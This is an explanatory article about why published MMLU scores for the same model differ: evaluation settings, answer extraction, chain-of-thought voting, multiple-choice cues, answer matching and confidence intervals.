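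CoRA removes Llama 3.1 8B's six-point lead over DeepSeek's model, which is reasonable given how rarely either is right in every version. But the formula gives odd results at the extremes. A model with 90% accuracy that got every question wrong in at least one version would score 0.09, while a random guesser would score about 0.19. CoRA also can't be read directly as a share of questions, unlike the two numbers it combines. And because the software reads only the first token of each response, a model that sometimes starts with a word instead of a letter looks inconsistent even if its choice never changes.

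Another option is to change how the answer is read. *When Benchmarks are Targets* recommends listing the options in the prompt and scoring the text of each answer, which cut Llama 2 7B Chat's RStd from 16.1 to 3.5. This method also lowered every model's accuracy, by 4 to 17 points, and the team says it doesn't make rankings fully stable.

The other remedies require more answers to every question. For the 14,042 questions of MMLU, the totals are:

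| Procedure | Answers per question | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 1 | 14,042 |
| Original and two shuffles (Gupta and colleagues) | 3 | 42,126 |
| Four orders, each option once in each position | 4 | 56,168 |
| CoRA | 20 | 280,840 |
| All orders of the options | 24 | 337,008 |

Nalbandyan and colleagues' full procedure also takes 24 answers per question on MMLU-Pro: nine with different prompts, ten with the correct answer in different positions and five repeats with random sampling. Even 24 may be practical with letter scoring. Four orders are a more realistic limit for a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens per question, and those responses are enough to report average accuracy, worst-case accuracy and selection bias.

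## Why do published MMLU scores for the same model differ?

Two publishers can report different MMLU scores for the same model without either making a mistake, because each chooses its own evaluation settings and publishes only the score. In the best-documented disputes, from 2023 and 2024, most of the difference came from details that the label "MMLU" doesn't specify. Developers now disclose more of their settings, but the settings still differ.

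### LLaMA, Falcon and the 2023 leaderboard

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores there than in Meta's paper, and that Falcon-40B, a smaller open model, scored higher than the largest LLaMA model. To find out why, Hugging Face ran eight base models through three programs: HELM, the early-2023 version of lm-evaluation-harness that the leaderboard used, and the original code from the test's creators. All three put five solved examples in the prompt.

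| Base model | HELM (%) | Old harness (%) | Original code (%) | Old harness minus original (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7 | 48.8 | 63.6 | −14.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.3 | 45.7 | 58.4 | −12.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 55.8 | −3.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.1 | 37.7 | 47.0 | −9.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | 33.9 | 34.2 | 35.1 | −0.9 |
| RedPajama-7B | 27.5 | 34.0 | 26.9 | +7.1 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6 | 33.3 | 26.2 | +7.1 |
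| Falcon-7B | 27.8 | 35.0 | 25.4 | +9.6 |

Falcon-40B led only under the old harness. Falcon-7B was last under the original code and fifth under the old harness, ahead of LLaMA-7B.

The scores differ mainly because the programs read the model's answer in different ways. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters, HELM had the model generate a letter, and the old harness compared the probabilities of whole answers. The prompts also differed slightly. HELM and the old harness both put "Question:" before each question, and the old harness also added "Choices:" and left out the line naming the subject. HELM and the original code still agreed to within 2.4 points on every model.

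Accounts differ on what those whole answers contained. Hugging Face says they were the letter followed by the text of the option. In *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, a public discussion on the leaderboard's site, a participant speaking for the harness says they were the text alone. In the discussion's example, which asks for the degree of a field extension and offers the options 0, 4, 2 and 6, the original code looks for "B" and the old harness looked for "4".

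The second account fits the scores better. If the letter came first, a capable model would copy the matching text from the prompt with near certainty. The text would then add almost nothing to any option's total, and the result would be close to ordinary letter scoring. Scoring the text alone measures something different. When Biderman and colleagues later compared it with letter scoring, Mistral-7B scored ten points lower on text and Falcon-7B almost four points higher. The table shows a similar pattern. The three weakest models were near chance with letters, so their scores could hardly fall, and they could make some use of the wording. The strongest could already handle letters, so text scoring only added the effects of length and common wording. The gap between the best and worst scores shrank from 38 points to 19.

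That doesn't explain why LLaMA-30B lost 12.7 points and Falcon-40B only 3.1, when the two were less than three points apart under the original code. A second fault probably explains LLaMA's larger drop. Users in another discussion, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, traced part of the problem to how the harness split the prompt and the answer into tokens, which put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. One estimated that a later version of the harness would raise the scores of LLaMA-based models by about 5 points on average.

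Volunteers fixed both faults. One change made the harness compare letters, as the original code does, and another corrected the tokenisation. The volunteer who made the first change then got 46.9% for LLaMA-13B, the same as in Meta's paper, and 32.2% for LLaMA-7B, compared with 35.1% in the paper. Hugging Face then updated the whole leaderboard.

The choice of convention can change which model ranks higher. In the table, Falcon-40B leads LLaMA-65B by 3.9 points in one column and trails it by 7.8 in another. Some participants doubted that the choice was important, and one argued that the models' relative order would still be right because every model had received the same prompt. The participant speaking for the harness also thought the choice shouldn't matter, but added that "if it does matter that's a condemnation of our eval benchmarks". That is a little too strong, because the conventions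 measure different things, and a benchmark can be useful under one of them as long as everybody knows which one was used.

In the same discussion, the engineer who had implemented MMLU for Meta's paper explained that some prompts with five examples were too long for the model, so the software cut off their beginning. The result therefore depended on how much text a model could take in. No one who published a score mentioned the cutting. It removes the subject line and some examples, and another participant warned that cutting from the end instead would remove the question itself.

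Disputes with the same cause have continued. *Beyond Metrics* (Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues, 2024) compared three evaluation frameworks and attributed most of the disparities on multiple-choice tests to how each selects the final answer. In *MMLU doesn't match on lm-evaluation-harness*, yixinsong couldn't reproduce the published MMLU score of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The model's developers at Hugging Face replied that they had used cloze scoring instead of scoring the answer letters. Cloze scoring is a sensible choice for so small a model, but they still published the result as an MMLU score.

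### How Gemini Ultra reached 90%

When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it presented the model as the first to outperform human experts on MMLU. Google's launch page showed 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Google noted in a footnote that evaluations of earlier models used different prompting techniques.

GPT-4's score came from the usual prompt with five solved examples. Gemini Ultra's came from a procedure that combines chain-of-thought prompting with a vote. An evaluator can get a chain of thought by asking for it or by including reasoning in the solved examples. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, gives essentially the same response each time. Drawing each token at random according to its probability instead gives a different chain of thought on each run, and sometimes a different answer.

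Google's *Gemini*, the technical report published with the model, calls the procedure uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought. For each question it works like this:

1. The model writes 32 chains of thought with random sampling, each ending in an answer.
2. The evaluator counts the answers and finds the most common one.
3. If its share of the 32 is above a threshold, that answer counts.
4. If not, the evaluator discards the vote and uses the model's greedy answer, given without any chain of thought.

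Google set the threshold separately for each model by trying values on the validation questions. Suppose it is 60%. If 24 of the 32 chains end in B, the answer is B. If 12 end in B, 11 in C and 9 in D, B falls short of the threshold, and the greedy answer, say C, counts instead.

A vote helps on questions where the right answer is the model's most frequent one. If each chain is right half the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other three options, the most common answer among 32 chains is nearly always right. A vote hurts when the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If each chain has a 30% chance of giving the right answer and a 50% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, the vote is right only about 10% of the time. The fallback in step 4 is meant to limit this kind of damage, since Google reasons that sampled chains may do worse than the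 greedy answer when a model is clearly inconsistent.

The launch page compared this procedure with an ordinary run of GPT-4. The report has the figures for a fairer comparison.

| Method | Gemini Ultra (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples (GPT-4's score as OpenAI reported it) | 83.7 | 86.4 | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| Greedy answers, both run by Google | 84.0 | 84.2 | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
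| Vote of 32 chains, no fallback | 85.0 | 87.3 | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
| Vote of 32 chains with fallback | 90.0 | 87.3 | Gemini Ultra by 2.7 |

The launch page shows Gemini Ultra 3.6 points ahead of GPT-4. The lead shrinks to 2.7 points when both models are scored with the full procedure, and it disappears with any simpler method.

The last two rows are odd. Gemini Ultra's greedy answers scored 84.0% and its votes 85.0%, yet switching between them gave 90.0%. This is possible only if the two were right on different questions and the threshold was effective at selecting the correct one. The scores imply that the greedy answers beat the votes by 5 points of the total score, or about 700 questions, where there wasn't enough agreement, and that the votes beat the greedy answers by 6 points on the rest. GPT-4 gained nothing from the fallback, and Google doesn't explain why the two models differ so much.

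Mai and Liang objected that this was not a controlled comparison, because the method had raised Gemini Ultra's score well above its five-example result. They are right about the launch page. The report is harder to fault, since its main table gives the five-example score of 83.7% below the 90.04%, and also gives GPT-4's score with 32 chains, 87.29%. Using the method that suits each model best is also defensible if the aim is to find out what the model can do with any amount of computation. But 32 chains for each of 14,042 questions make 449,344 responses, not counting the greedy answers, while a person who asks Gemini a question gets one response.

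Whether Gemini Ultra scores above human experts depends on the test procedure. Its 90.04% is 0.24 points, or about 34 questions, above the expert score, which is only a rough estimate. With five examples and no vote, Gemini Ultra scored six points below the expert score.

The smaller Gemini Pro has an even wider range of published scores. Google reported 79.13% with a vote of eight chains of thought and 71.8% with five examples. Mai and Liang measured 70.0%, and they cite a study by Akter and colleagues that found 65.22%, also with five examples. The highest and lowest scores are almost 14 points apart, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and Gemini Pro with five examples each.

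### HELM reruns 25 models

In 2024, Mai and Liang addressed such disputes by testing 25 models with one program and comparing the results with those the developers had reported. They gave each model the same five examples per subject, required it to generate the answer letter, and used the whole test. They published every prompt and response on HELM.

| Model | Reported by developer (%) | HELM (%) | Change (points) |
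|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8 | 84.6 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 86.4 | 82.4 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.5 | 79.3 | −0.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5 | 73.5 | −5.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 77.6 | 77.8 | +0.2 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 73.4 | 74.4 | +1.0 |
| Claude Instant | 73.4 | 68.8 | −4.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 64.3 | 66.1 | +1.8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 60.1 | 56.6 | −3.5 |

Anthropic's Claude 2.1 scored 0.9 points higher than Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B in the developers' figures, but 4.3 points lower in HELM's run. Among all 25 models, Claude 2.1 dropped from sixth place to eleventh.

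All eight models that were available only through a company's own service scored lower in HELM than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average. The 17 models with downloadable weights scored 0.5 points higher on average, and only four of them scored lower. Anyone can run an open model with the standard prompt, so it is hard for its developer to report a score that others can't repeat. This is only a tendency, since Mistral 7B, an open model, scored 3.5 points lower in HELM than its developer had reported.

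Several things could lower the closed models' scores. Mai and Liang say that OpenAI and Google tested internal versions of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 that outsiders couldn't use, and that developers often gave too little information about their prompts for anyone to recreate them. The Gemini report lists Claude 2 at 78.5% with five examples and a chain of thought, and Mai and Liang use the same figure as the reported score for Claude 2.1. If this is the same result, Claude reasoned before answering in the developer's test but not in HELM's, which could account for much of the five-point gap.

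HELM's prompts also differed slightly between models. Anthropic's service rejected any request to a Claude 2 model that wasn't formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant, so Mai and Liang had to rewrite the standard prompt for it. Claude 3 needed the extra instruction to answer with a single letter. These changes might have lowered or raised the Claude models' scores, but they can't explain the whole pattern, because GPT-4 got the standard prompt and still lost 4 points.

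The rerun better shows how these models compare under the same conditions. It may not be a better measure of what each model can do, because a prompt designed for base models may hold back chat models, which here were mostly the closed models.

HELM also has two leaderboards with different MMLU scores for the same models. The rerun covers all 57 subjects, while HELM Lite averages only abstract algebra, college chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. In 2020, GPT-3's scores in two of these subjects differed by more than 40 points, so a five-subject average depends heavily on which subjects are chosen. A HELM Lite score and a developer's figure are therefore results from two different tests.

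### What model reports state now

Recent reports that still include MMLU use it mostly for base models and usually describe their settings in more detail than reports from 2023 did. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists MMLU scores of 88.7% and 90.1% for its two new base models and 87.8% for their predecessor, all with five examples and exact matching of the answer. DeepSeek ran all three in an internal framework with the same settings and treats gaps of up to 0.3 points as ties. The three scores are therefore comparable, but nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison with the same software. For the finished chat models, DeepSeek reports scores on the harder MMLU-Pro instead.

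*TuringLLM* (2026) gives more detail, specifying the test questions, five examples in a fixed order, and the same prompts, answer extraction and scoring for every model in its tables. *MobileMoE* (2026), about small models for phones, instead names public software, lm-evaluation-harness, and reports using its standard MMLU task with five examples, greedy decoding, and reasoning turned off for chat models. Its score is the easiest of these for an outsider to check, because the harness supplies most of the details the report leaves out.

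A paper can describe its own scoring method carefully and still report competitors' scores that were produced in other ways. *K2-V2* (2025), on an open model with reasoning training, scores MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the options. For other developers' models, it reports the best of the published results and the team's own reproductions. This rule favors competitors, which makes a lead over them more convincing, but it can put scores from different prompts and extraction methods in one row. A competitor with many published scores also has more chances of a high one.

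Another approach is to print several MMLU scores. *Think Twice* (2026), the report on the Metis-1.6 models, gives each base model a plain MMLU score, one with five examples and one from cloze scoring, all from one harness. This is useful because which of two models ranks higher can depend on the version reported. One model in the table scored 74.6%, 76.7% and 48.0%, and another scored 77.4%, 71.9% and 49.2%. The second model leads by 2.8 points on the plain version, trails by 4.8 with five examples, and leads by 1.2 with cloze scoring. Its score is 5.5 points lower with the examples than without them, although all the older models in *When Benchmarks are Targets* scored higher with examples. The ranking reverses in the same way on MMLU-Redux, so the reversal isn't an error in one row.

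A reasoning model's score can also depend on its reasoning level, a setting that didn't exist in 2023. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) tests two open models at low, medium and high reasoning levels, which the user selects with a line in the prompt. Each model therefore has three official MMLU scores.

| Reasoning level | gpt-oss-120b (%) | gpt-oss-20b (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 85.9 | 80.4 |
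| Medium | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| High | 90.0 | 85.3 |

The small model at the high level scores nearly as well as the large model at the low level. OpenAI's headline comparisons use the high level, with one response per question and no vote, so OpenAI's 90.0% and Gemini Ultra's 90.0% come from very different procedures.

In an outside test of the same models, *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports far lower scores, 66% for the large model and 69% for the small one. Citing statistical tests with p-values below 0.01, the paper concludes that the small model really is better on MMLU and suggests that the large one's architecture or training is at fault. A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for a difference, but it can't rule out a prompt that suits one model badly or an extraction rule that misses its answers, because those errors recur on every run.

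The 24-point gap between the table's 66% and OpenAI's 90.0% is much more likely to come from the evaluation than from the model. The table averages the team's own results with published ones, so if OpenAI's figure was among them, the team's own run must have scored well below 66%. Elsewhere the paper gives the large model 64%, and it gives Llama 4 Scout 99% on MMLU in the text but 85% in the table. The team also limited responses to about 2,000 tokens and penalised repetition, either of which can hurt a reasoning model's performance, but they didn't test whether this caused the low scores. OpenAI's results put the large model ahead at every reasoning level.

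Even evaluators who use well-known software don't all use the same prompt. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, compared how four current libraries present GPQA Diamond, another four-option test. Their wording differed, and some added a system message (a general instruction placed before the question). Their default temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses each token, ranged from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss at the high reasoning level, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, that spread could be due to chance, and repeated runs with the same prompt and temperature varied about as much. Epoch AI also found that developers' GPQA Diamond scores matched those of independent runs.

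When evaluators use open models through a hosting company instead of running them themselves, the choice of company affected results more than the prompt did. Some companies returned empty or shortened responses. Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the correct reasoning level for gpt-oss from OpenRouter, the service that forwarded the requests, so the model performed the same at all three levels. OpenAI's MMLU scores for the large gpt-oss model differ by 4.1 points between levels, so an evaluator whose requests lost this setting could unknowingly publish a score under the wrong level.

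### The same model in a chat window

Most people use commercial models through a chatbot, while evaluators usually use an API, which lets software send prompts to a model directly. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (published September 2026), Wang and colleagues tested whether the two give the same results. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts both ways to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families, on nine benchmarks including MMLU. They asked every question five times, each time in a new chat, and submitted the API and chatbot versions within seconds of each other. They turned off memory, personalisation and web search, though they could only instruct Gemini not to search.

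Across all nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 points lower in the chatbots than through the API, and every system had a drop, ranging from 1.9 to 4.6 points. Chatbot answers were also less consistent. Two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API. The largest such drop on MMLU was 8.2 points, for GPT-5.3 Instant.

System rankings on MMLU also carried over poorly from API to chatbot. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems by API score and again by chatbot score, then compared the two orders using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.11 on MMLU and 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Scores on AA-Omniscience ranged from about 12% to 63%, while the MMLU scores all lay between about 92% and 96%, so a change of a point or two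 on MMLU could move a system several places. The low correlation is therefore better evidence that MMLU no longer separates these systems than that chatbots systematically change their order.

These MMLU scores aren't comparable with the others in this section either, because the team used Metabench, a selection of 858 especially informative questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU. Asking tens of thousands of questions through chat windows would have taken too long.

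The cause of the gap is unclear. Chatbots add hidden instructions to each conversation, and when the team added publicly circulating versions of those instructions to their API requests, the answers became about as inconsistent as the chatbots'. But the average accuracy gap fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. These figures are larger than 3.4 because they cover five of the systems and measure the size of each gap regardless of which side scored higher. In smaller trials on two other benchmarks, changing the temperature did not significantly affect accuracy. Changing the amount of reasoning did in only one case, and the effect was too small to explain the general gap.

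The companies may also serve slightly different models in the two places, which would account for part of the 3.4 points. Wang and colleagues matched the models by name and documentation but couldn't verify that they were the same, and they tested only one type of subscription per company.

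## Does the multiple-choice format itself inflate scores or change rankings?

*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) estimates that only about 7% of requests in a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations ask the model to evaluate or compare given answers. Every MMLU question requires this, and the options raise scores well above what the same models achieve when they have to write the answer themselves. It is less clear whether the options also change which model ranks higher.

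### What the options give away

The simplest way the multiple-choice format raises scores is by giving a blind guess a one-in-four chance of being right. The correction for chance removes this benefit, but not the benefit of ruling out options. A model that knows 60 answers out of 100, and guesses between the right answer and one wrong option on each of the others, will score 80% on average, or about 73% after correction. But ruling out an option usually takes some knowledge, so not all of the difference between 60% and 73% is inflation.

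The options also let a model check its work. If it calculates a number that isn't on the list, it can try again or choose the nearest one. Sometimes the correct option also looks different from the others. In their slides for *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and Ravichander give the example of an algebra question that asks for all the zeros of a polynomial. The options are "1", "2", "2, 3" and "6", and the correct answer, "2, 3", is the only one with two numbers.

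*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MMLU-Pro about the total change in entropy when a gas expands. Nine of the ten options end in "J/K", and the correct one is "0". Google's Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88 J/K and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K, which is wrong. It could have answered correctly without any chemistry by choosing the only option that doesn't end in "J/K".

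### Models that see only the options

Researchers measure how much the answer options reveal by removing the question and still asking the model for a letter. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, did this with four open models on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. They also removed the questions from the solved examples in the prompt. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model scored significantly higher than if it had always given the most common correct letter.

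More recent models also do well. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from 1,000 random MMLU questions, without solved examples. These are the results for six of the models.

| Model | Options only, direct answer (%) | Options only, reasoning first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.5 | 45.3 |
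| GPT-4.1 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41.7 | 44.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Command R | 38.8 | 40.4 |

All the scores are far above 25%, and adding an "I don't know" option usually lowered them by only a point or two, and by five at most.

Memorised answer letters are an unlikely explanation, at least for the older models. *Artifacts or Abduction* tested this with prompts that included the question but no useful options, such as four copies of the correct answer. Only a model that remembered the letter could do well, and the models hardly ever did better than always choosing the most common letter. They also did worse on MMLU when they judged each option separately as true or false, so part of their success came from comparing the options.

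A model can use such a comparison to guess the missing question. Given the options "oil", "coal", "trees" and "aluminum", a model in the 2025 study guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource, and chose trees. When models wrote down a guess like this on MMLU, it matched the real question 77% of the time if they then chose the correct option, and 13% of the time if they chose a wrong one. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue that this takes real knowledge and shouldn't count as cheating. That seems right, although a model's written reasoning may not show how it chose.

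To look for cues in the options, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct one without seeing the question. On questions it hadn't trained on, it scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, or about 19% and 34% after correction for chance. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra options that MMLU-Pro added to make guessing harder, and a trained model can apparently learn to tell them from the originals. Models without such training seem to pick up fewer of these cues. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) used ordinary prompts and found that, relative to chance, most models gained less from the options alone on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU.

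None of these figures can be subtracted from an ordinary MMLU score. A model that gets 45% from the options alone would probably have known many of those answers anyway, and it may ignore the cues when it can read the question. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested whether models rely on the options even when they can read the question. They used 820 commonsense questions, arranged so that different questions share the same options. For example, "the sun" and "rain" are the options for both a question about what some aerosols block and one about what increases moisture. A model that relied on the options would give the same answer to both. The 12 models showed no sign of doing so, which is good evidence against the worst interpretation of the options-only scores, though the questions weren't from MMLU.

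### Letting the model answer freely

A more direct test keeps the question and removes the options. Raman and colleagues did this with 27 models on questions from 15 benchmarks. They report that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Guessing explains only a small part of this gap. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% without options, and random guesses on the questions it missed would have raised that to 83.0%. But a program graded the free answers by comparing text, numbers and formulas, so it may have rejected correct answers that were worded differently, which would exaggerate the gap.

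Chandak and colleagues address this problem with answer matching, which uses a second language model to compare the free answer with the correct one.

1. The evaluator removes questions that make no sense without their options or that have several correct answers.
2. The evaluated model gets only the question. It can reason as long as it likes, then marks its final answer.
3. The second model, the matcher, gets the question, the final answer and the text of the correct option, called the reference.
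4. The matcher returns 1 if the answer contains everything in the reference, in any wording, and 0 if not. "Labrador" matches "dog", but "dog" doesn't match "Labrador". Numbers must be within 1%.
5. The score is the share of answers that get a 1.

The prompt instructs the matcher to judge only whether the answer matches the reference answer, not whether it is correct. This is much easier than judging correctness because it doesn't require knowledge of the subject.

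To compare grading methods, Chandak and colleagues used Scott's π, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

```
π = (observed agreement - expected agreement) / (1 - expected agreement)
expected agreement = m² + (1 - m)²
m = share of responses marked right, averaged over the two graders
```

If two graders each mark half the responses correct, a π of 0.26 means they agree on 63% of them, and a π of 0.97 means 98.5%. The first comparison used Qwen2.5-7B's responses to hard competition problems from the MATH benchmark, where software can reliably check free-form answers.

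| Method | Agreement with the software check (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Evaluated model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

A small matcher with the reference answer did far better than a much larger judge without it. The low figures for multiple choice and cloze scoring are harder to interpret, because the matchers and the judge graded the same free answer that the software checked, while the last three methods each took a new result from the model. Even two free answers to the same question would sometimes disagree, but that can't be the whole explanation. In 85% of the multiple-choice errors, the model was marked correct with the options but answered wrongly without them.

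For MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, two of the paper's authors graded free answers from four models by hand. They kept only questions that both considered specific enough and that had a single correct answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond. As a matcher, Qwen3-4B agreed with the human grades almost as well as the two people agreed with each other, and larger matchers did as well as the people. Judges without the reference agreed less with the human grades, and multiple-choice scoring agreed least. Because the human graders also worked from the reference, these results show only that a matcher can compare two answers and don't test whether the reference is right.

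### Do the rankings change?

Chandak and colleagues then ranked 17 models on those questions by multiple choice and by answer matching. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked higher under answer matching. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA Diamond. Some of the changes in rank were statistically significant. Scores on GPQA Diamond were more than 20 points lower under answer matching, and the best model reached only 60%. Using a different matcher caused no significant changes in rank.

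By contrast, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that six commercial chatbots scored higher on multiple choice than on free answers but ranked the same in both formats. The chatbots, which had web search, answered questions about facts in same-day BBC articles. For one day's questions, the study compared five-option multiple choice with free answers, which three language models graded against the correct answer. Across 850 pairs of responses, accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70.2% to 71.1% without, depending on the grader. The ranking was the same with all three graders.

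Blind guessing among five options would have added only about 6 of those 16 points. The options may also have helped the systems search. If a system finds a different article on the same topic and that article's figure isn't among the options, the system can search again.

Removing the options reverses the order of two models only if the leader loses more points than the other model and the difference exceeds its original lead. In the news test, the weakest system, GPT-4o mini, lost the most (22 points) and stronger ones lost less (13 for Grok 4 and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro), so the gaps mostly widened. In Chandak and colleagues' comparison, some models that ranked high with options lost more than models below them. That comparison also had more pairs that could change order, with 136 among its 17 models compared with 15 among the six in the news test.

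The studies also used different kinds of models and questions. All six news systems are commercial chatbots, while Chandak and colleagues included many open models, and most of the models that fell were open. The news questions ask for one specific detail, and in the main experiment more than 70% of errors came from failing to find the right source, which answer options don't directly fix. Many MMLU-Pro questions require a calculation, and a list of possible results helps check it. These explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them. Neither used the original MMLU, so it is unknown how much its rankings depend on the options. The safest reading is that multiple choice preserves the order of models that are similar in kind and have very different scores, and is less reliable for models that were trained differently and have close scores.

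### Is multiple choice still worth using?

Defenders of multiple choice usually argue that it is easy to score and objective. Anyone can compare a letter with the answer key, and the result doesn't depend on a second model that may change or disappear. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber add that the popular alternative, in which people or models judge replies to typical user requests, is hard to extend to every subject, hard to reproduce and easy to game.

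For models that reason in writing, cost is a weak argument for multiple choice over answer matching. In Chandak and colleagues' tests, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they had options. They often solved the problem first, failed to find their answer on the list, and then started again or went through the options one by one. Letter scoring of a base model is still far cheaper than either method.

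Objectivity is a better argument for multiple choice. Chandak and colleagues didn't test how the matcher handles responses meant to fool it, such as a vague answer or several answers at once. Their prompt allows a response to include additional correct answers, which could make it easier to get credit for a list of guesses. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only with the matcher.

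The most serious practical problem, as with cloze scoring, is that many questions depend on their options. An automatic filter kept about 5,500 of MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions, and human graders then accepted 493 of the 800 they sampled from those. This suggests that little more than a quarter of the test is suitable for free answers. The losses were uneven, with far fewer questions left in law, psychology and history. A free-answer version of MMLU would therefore give more weight to science and mathematics, and a lower score on it would reflect both the new format and the different mix of questions.

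Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber want to reform multiple choice rather than abandon it. They consider it suitable for testing reading comprehension and the ability to recognise a correct fact, but not for testing writing or for questions of opinion. Where possible, they would remove the options and have models write short answers. Where the options stay, they suggest also asking for an explanation. In their example, a model that chooses "fuel" when asked what heat, light and sound are forms of, but correctly explains that they are forms of energy, could get partial credit. However, having to grade explanations would give up much of the format's objectivity.

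They also propose elimination scoring, in which a model crosses out options until it is no longer sure. This reveals partial knowledge that a single-letter answer doesn't show. To improve the questions, they suggest using the same source and style for right and wrong options, so that no option stands out. One example from the 2025 options-only study is a question about which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose "car engine" because the other three objects belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced that option with "gas stove", the model wrongly chose "glass bottle". Rewriting MMLU this way would make new scores incomparable with old ones.

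Raman and colleagues tested a compromise that needs no new questions and no matcher. The model first reasons about the question without the options, then sees them and must choose a letter immediately. Under this procedure, multiple-choice scores remained a good indicator of how well models answered without options. The model can still guess correctly by luck, and the procedure works only for models whose reasoning can be switched off for the second step.

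## When does a gap between two MMLU scores mean something?

Suppose model A scores 88.0% on MMLU and model B scores 87.5%. The half-point gap amounts to 70 of the 14,042 questions. It may reflect a real difference in knowledge, but it may also come from different evaluation settings, mistakes in the answer key or luck, and statistics can measure only the luck.

### Sampling error

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. Another sample would give a slightly different score, and the standard error estimates how much scores typically vary from sample to sample.

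```
standard error = sqrt( p × (1 - p) / n )

p = accuracy, n = number of questions
```

For a score of 88% on the full test, the standard error is 0.27 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 87.5% to 88.5%. On a sample of 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.0 points and the interval runs from 86% to 90%. The macro-average is a little noisier than the micro-average because it gives small subjects more weight. For a model that scores 88% in every subject, the standard error of the macro-average is 0.33 points.

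MMLU's 14,042 questions are not a random sample. Finding out which of two models answers more of them correctly requires no standard error, as long as each model gives the same answers on every run. The standard error matters for the broader claim that the higher-scoring model would also do better on other questions of this kind.

The formula also assumes that questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

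### Comparing models question by question

Two models tend to miss many of the same questions. Suppose models A and B both answer the same 11,901 questions correctly and both miss the same 1,299. Any gap between their scores then comes from the remaining 842 questions, 6% of the test. Only A is right on 456 of these, and only B is right on the other 386.

```
b = questions only A gets right, c = questions only B gets right

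gap                             = (b - c) / n
standard error, paired          = sqrt( b + c - (b - c)²/n ) / n
standard error, independent     = sqrt( (error of A)² + (error of B)² )
```

The standard error of the gap is 0.21 points if the comparison is paired and 0.39 if it treats the two scores as independent. The usual 95% test requires a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. The half-point gap is 2.4 standard errors when paired but only 1.3 when independent, so it passes only the paired test.

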